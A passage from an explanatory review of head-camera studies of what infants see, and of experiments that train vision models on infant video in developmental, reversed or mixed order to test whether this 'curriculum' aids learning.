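Faces follow a similar pattern. According to Jayaraman and Smith, three people account for over 95% of the face images in early infancy, and still for about 80% at age one. They explain both patterns by how bodies move through space. An infant spends the day in the same few rooms with the same people and things, rather than jumping from one setting to another. One favourite sippy cup may therefore account for most of an infant's views of cups.

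The objects that appeared most often at mealtimes also tended to have names that children learn early. Clerkin and colleagues grouped the objects using published norms for children's vocabulary. Objects in the earliest group had names that at least half of 16-month-olds understand, and those in the next group had other names that at least half of 30-month-olds say. The infants in the recordings were only 8 to 10 months old, so they were seeing the common objects months before most children learn the names. Smith and Slone take this as a sign that frequently seeing an object prepares an infant to learn its name.

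That is plausible, but the link could arise in other ways. Parents probably talk more about the things that are always on the table, and infants get to hold many of them, so hearing the name or handling the object may matter more than seeing it. The vocabulary norms also come from other children, so they cannot show whether an infant who saw more spoons learned "spoon" sooner. Mealtimes are also unusually repetitive, since the table and highchair are there every time. A count over whole days might produce a different list of common objects, with perhaps less uneven frequencies.

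Counting the images that contain an object also doesn't measure how prominent the object is. At 8 to 10 months the scenes are often cluttered, and a chair in the background counts as much as the cup in front of the infant. When a one-year-old picks up the cup, it becomes much larger than everything else in view, but the count would not change.

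## What the changing views may do for learning, in infants and in models

A two-year-old who hears the word "tractor" once, while looking at a green one, will recognise red and antique tractors as tractors too, and won't mistake trucks for them. Younger toddlers learn names slowly and make many mistakes. In their 2017 essay, Smith and Slone suggested that part of the difference may come from what children have seen by the age of two, and in what order. They call this order a curriculum, which in machine learning means the order in which a learner receives its training data. Smith and three colleagues returned to the idea in a 2018 paper, *The developing infant creates a curriculum for statistical learning*.

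### The curriculum argument

The argument has three premises, and the evidence for them varies greatly in strength. One is that infants' views change in a regular order, and the head-camera counts of faces and hands support this. Another is that the infant's own development sets the order, through the developmental gates described earlier. The evidence for this is partial, because what infants see also depends on their parents, and Smith and Slone count parents' behaviour among the causes.

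The remaining premise, that the order of these views helps children learn, is a hypothesis that Smith and Slone "strongly suspect" is true. Early stages of the visual system pick out simple features such as edges, and later stages combine these into faces, cups and letters. Every image passes through the same early stages, so Smith and Slone reason that months of close-up faces would tune the stages that a toddler later uses to recognise objects.

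Toddlers then gain a different kind of experience by handling objects, because turning a toy gives them many different views of it. In one study that Smith and Slone describe, 15-month-olds who saw toys from more varied orientations knew more object names six months later. This is a correlation, and children who handle toys more may differ in other ways.

Experiments on newly hatched chicks come closer to showing that early visual experience affects learning. Chicks that had seen only one rotating object could recognise it from new angles, but only if it had moved slowly and smoothly. Seeing a few objects for a long time can therefore be enough for a chick to learn this. The experiments did not test whether seeing faces before objects helps learning.

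Smith and Slone also acknowledge a reason for doubt, since machine learning has made great progress without staged training, and a learner that can handle examples in any order is arguably more powerful.

Researchers cannot rearrange what an infant sees in the first year, but they can train computer models on different recordings. Sheybani and colleagues describe an early example by Bambach and colleagues (2018), who trained an image-recognition network on head-camera pictures from toddlers and adults in the same surroundings. The network learned to classify objects better from the toddlers' pictures, in which the objects were larger and the views of each object more varied. This suggests that toddlers' views are good training material, but the study did not test whether younger infants' views should come first.

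### Simple edges in the first three months

The earliest views differ from later ones in more than faces. In laboratories, young infants look longest at high-contrast patterns with only a few edges. In *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants*, Anderson, Candy and colleagues (2024) asked whether such patterns are also common in what infants see at home. Ten infants aged 3 to 13 weeks and ten adults wore the same model of head camera, and the researchers analysed 25,000 images from each group. Software measured how many edges each image contained, how much the edges ran in one direction, how strong the contrast was, and how much of the contrast lay in coarse rather than fine detail.

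The infants' and adults' images did not differ greatly on any single measure, but they did on combinations of measures. Of the infants' images, 64% scored above the infant median on at least two of the four measures, compared with 43% of the adults'. When an algorithm sorted the images into three clusters, the one with the simplest edges contained 73% of the infants' images, or about 44 minutes of every recorded hour, and 52% of the adults'.

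People then labelled the images that were both simple and high in visible contrast, which made up 27% of the infants' total. Over 80% of these showed windows, doors, walls, lights or similar features. Together, these percentages imply that infants had such scenes in view for about 13 minutes an hour. That is nearly as long as they had faces in view in the home studies, so a description of early vision that covers only faces is incomplete.

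Simple, visible scenes also stayed in view longer for infants (19 seconds on average) than for adults (14.5 seconds). This difference was only modestly significant (p = .029) in an analysis that allowed for differences between people. The other comparisons had far smaller p-values, but those tests treated 50,000 images from 20 people as independent.

Anderson and colleagues think infants turn towards patterns they can see clearly, or keep looking at ones that happen to be in front of them. Another possibility is that adults often lay young babies on their backs, where they would see the ceiling whatever they preferred. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also included no older infants, so it does not show when views become more complex. All the participants came from one community in the American Midwest.

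### Training models in the order infants grow

The most direct test of the curriculum idea is a 2023 experiment by Sheybani, Smith and colleagues. They trained models on Homeview recordings from infants aged 2 to 4, 6 to 8 and 10 to 12 months, with about 40 hours from each group. The training was self-supervised, meaning that the models learned from unlabelled video by predicting or matching parts of it. Their main model, VideoMAE, received 16-frame clips with most of each clip hidden, and learned to fill in the hidden parts.

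Training had three stages of equal length. One model received the video from youngest to oldest, another received it from oldest to youngest, and a third received a mixture of all ages throughout. A fourth received video from adults' head cameras first, then video from the two older infant groups.

The researchers then tested each model on videos it had not been trained on. One set showed people doing ten kinds of simple action with everyday objects, and another showed 101 kinds of activity from YouTube. A third set showed toys being moved and turned, and tested recognition of objects and movements. The table gives results for the first two sets. Each score is the percentage of test videos that the model matched most closely to a labelled video of the same action.

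| Training order | Everyday actions, after stage 1 | Everyday actions, after stage 3 | YouTube actions, after stage 1 | YouTube actions, after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest to oldest | 14.9% | 21.8% | 19.3% | 24.2% |
| Mixed ages | 11.7% | 20.7% | 12.5% | 22.8% |
| Adults, then older infants | 10.5% | 19.1% | 12.3% | 21.7% |
| Oldest to youngest | 10.1% | 17.7% | 10.7% | 20.8% |
| No training | 10.1% | – | 10.7% | – |

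Developmental order scored highest and reversed order lowest, but developmental order beat the mixture by only about one percentage point at the end. The scores are averages of three runs, each on a different part of the recordings, and the tables don't show how much the runs varied, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. The gap of three to four points between developmental and reversed order is more convincing.

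The reversed model seems to have done badly because it started learning late, not because it learned something harmful. After the first stage, on video from the oldest infants, it performed no better than an untrained model, and it had barely improved after the second. Nearly all of its learning took place in the final stage, on the youngest infants' video.

Further checks support this reading. The model trained in reverse order nearly caught up when it had more training on the youngest infants' video at the end. The researchers also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model after each batch of data, from a basic one to the widely used AdamW. With AdamW, the two orders ended with comparable scores on object recognition. Sheybani and colleagues connect their findings with critical periods, the early months when disrupted vision can cause lifelong problems. This comparison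 seems too strong, because a model that can catch up has no lasting deficit.

To find out what made the youngest infants' video useful, the researchers removed its likely advantages one at a time. They first made every clip a single still frame, so that no age group's video changed faster than another's. In a separate test, they chose frames in which edges made up about 6% of the pixels for every age group. Either change greatly reduced the gap between developmental and reversed order, which suggests that the advantage came from slow change and simple scenes. Developmental order also worked better with two other self-supervised methods, but by a smaller margin.

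This experiment provides little evidence about the shift from faces to hands, because the recordings stop at 12 months, before hands outnumber faces, and no version of the training removed faces or hands. A slow, simple view could equally be of a parent's face or a ceiling. Indiana University's summary of the project lists both among the large, stable things that often dominate the earliest scenes. The long runs of faces in the youngest infants' recordings may have contributed some of the slowness, but nobody has measured how much.

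### Imitating infants' eyesight

Young infants also see less detail and less colour than adults do. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) built these limits into a model's training. Their method, CATDiet, starts with blurred, nearly grey images and gradually makes them sharper and more colourful. It also trains the model to treat neighbouring video frames as similar. A longer version, CombDiet, uses CATDiet for the first 30% of training and ordinary images for the rest.

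In tests on videos of single objects, the order of the training stages affected the results. Cai and colleagues measured errors on images they had degraded with noise, blur and similar effects, as a percentage of an older network's errors, so lower scores are better. A model whose training went from grey to colour scored 84.8%, compared with 87.3% when the stages were shuffled and 94.1% when they were reversed.

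The researchers also trained CombDiet on SAYCam recordings of one child, using two self-supervised methods (SimCLR and DINO) and two network designs. The table shows how often each model recognised objects in that child's video and in ordinary photographs.

| Method and network | Child's video: CombDiet / shuffled / standard | Photographs: CombDiet / shuffled / standard |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 54.5% / 50.0% / 48.8% | 63.7% / 62.0% / 63.2% |
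| SimCLR, convolutional | 63.0% / 56.3% / 54.9% | 74.6% / 72.4% / 75.2% |
| DINO, transformer | 55.1% / 52.4% / 54.6% | 66.1% / 62.6% / 68.0% |
| DINO, convolutional | 59.9% / 43.5% / 52.6% | 75.9% / 65.6% / 74.9% |

CombDiet did best on the child's video in all four cases. On photographs it always beat the shuffled version, but standard training beat it in two of the four cases. Some shuffled models may have failed for reasons other than order. In a separate test with 50 kinds of object, CombDiet and standard training both reached about 80%, while one shuffled model reached only 16.8%. A score that low looks more like a breakdown in training than the normal effect of a bad order.

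Cai and colleagues changed the quality of the images over time but did not order the child's recordings by age, so their results concern the development of infants' eyesight and don't show whether changes in the content of what infants see matter. Anderson and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that blur adds much to an infant's views. When they filtered their images to approximate the vision of an eight-week-old, the share of infant images in the simplest cluster changed by less than one percentage point, because the scenes were already so simple. The filter made more difference to adults' images, but the share of simple images among them was still lower than among the infants' unfiltered images.

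### Models trained on BabyView

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from developmental order. The researchers trained a model to predict a video frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the frame itself. After training on 868 hours of BabyView video, the smaller version of the model could judge which of two points was further away with 94% accuracy. It reached 98% when trained on about 7,000 hours of more varied video.

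They also trained the model on 132 hours from a single child, recorded between 9 and 30 months of age. In some versions, the model went through the recordings once, in order of age, with clips shuffled only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. On tasks such as tracking motion and picking out objects, these versions performed about as well as the one trained without age order.

This doesn't contradict the Homeview experiment. Aw and colleagues' recordings began at nine months, so they lacked the slow, simple views that gave the Homeview models their head start. The recordings did cover much of the period in which hands become common, and age order brought no obvious advantage there. But Aw and colleagues did not try reversed order or test the learning of object names, which Smith and Slone expect toddlers' handling of objects to help.

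Names remain hard to learn from such recordings. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on BabyView video and its speech, then tested whether they could match words and sentences to pictures. Both performed near chance, although the same kinds of model did well after training on a similar number of captioned photographs. This is probably because people at home often talk about things that are not in front of the child. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well words matched images, BabyView scored 0.012 and the captioned photographs 0.916. Lin and colleagues did not vary the order of training, so their result doesn't count against a curriculum, but it shows that hundreds of hours of a child's views and the speech that goes with them are not enough for these models to learn names.

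Children have an advantage over models trained on recordings because they can influence what they see. Smith and Slone emphasise that what an infant sees at any moment depends partly on what the infant has already learned and wants to do. A toddler who is curious about the underside of a cup can turn it over, but a model trained on the toddler's recording can learn from that view only if the recording includes it.
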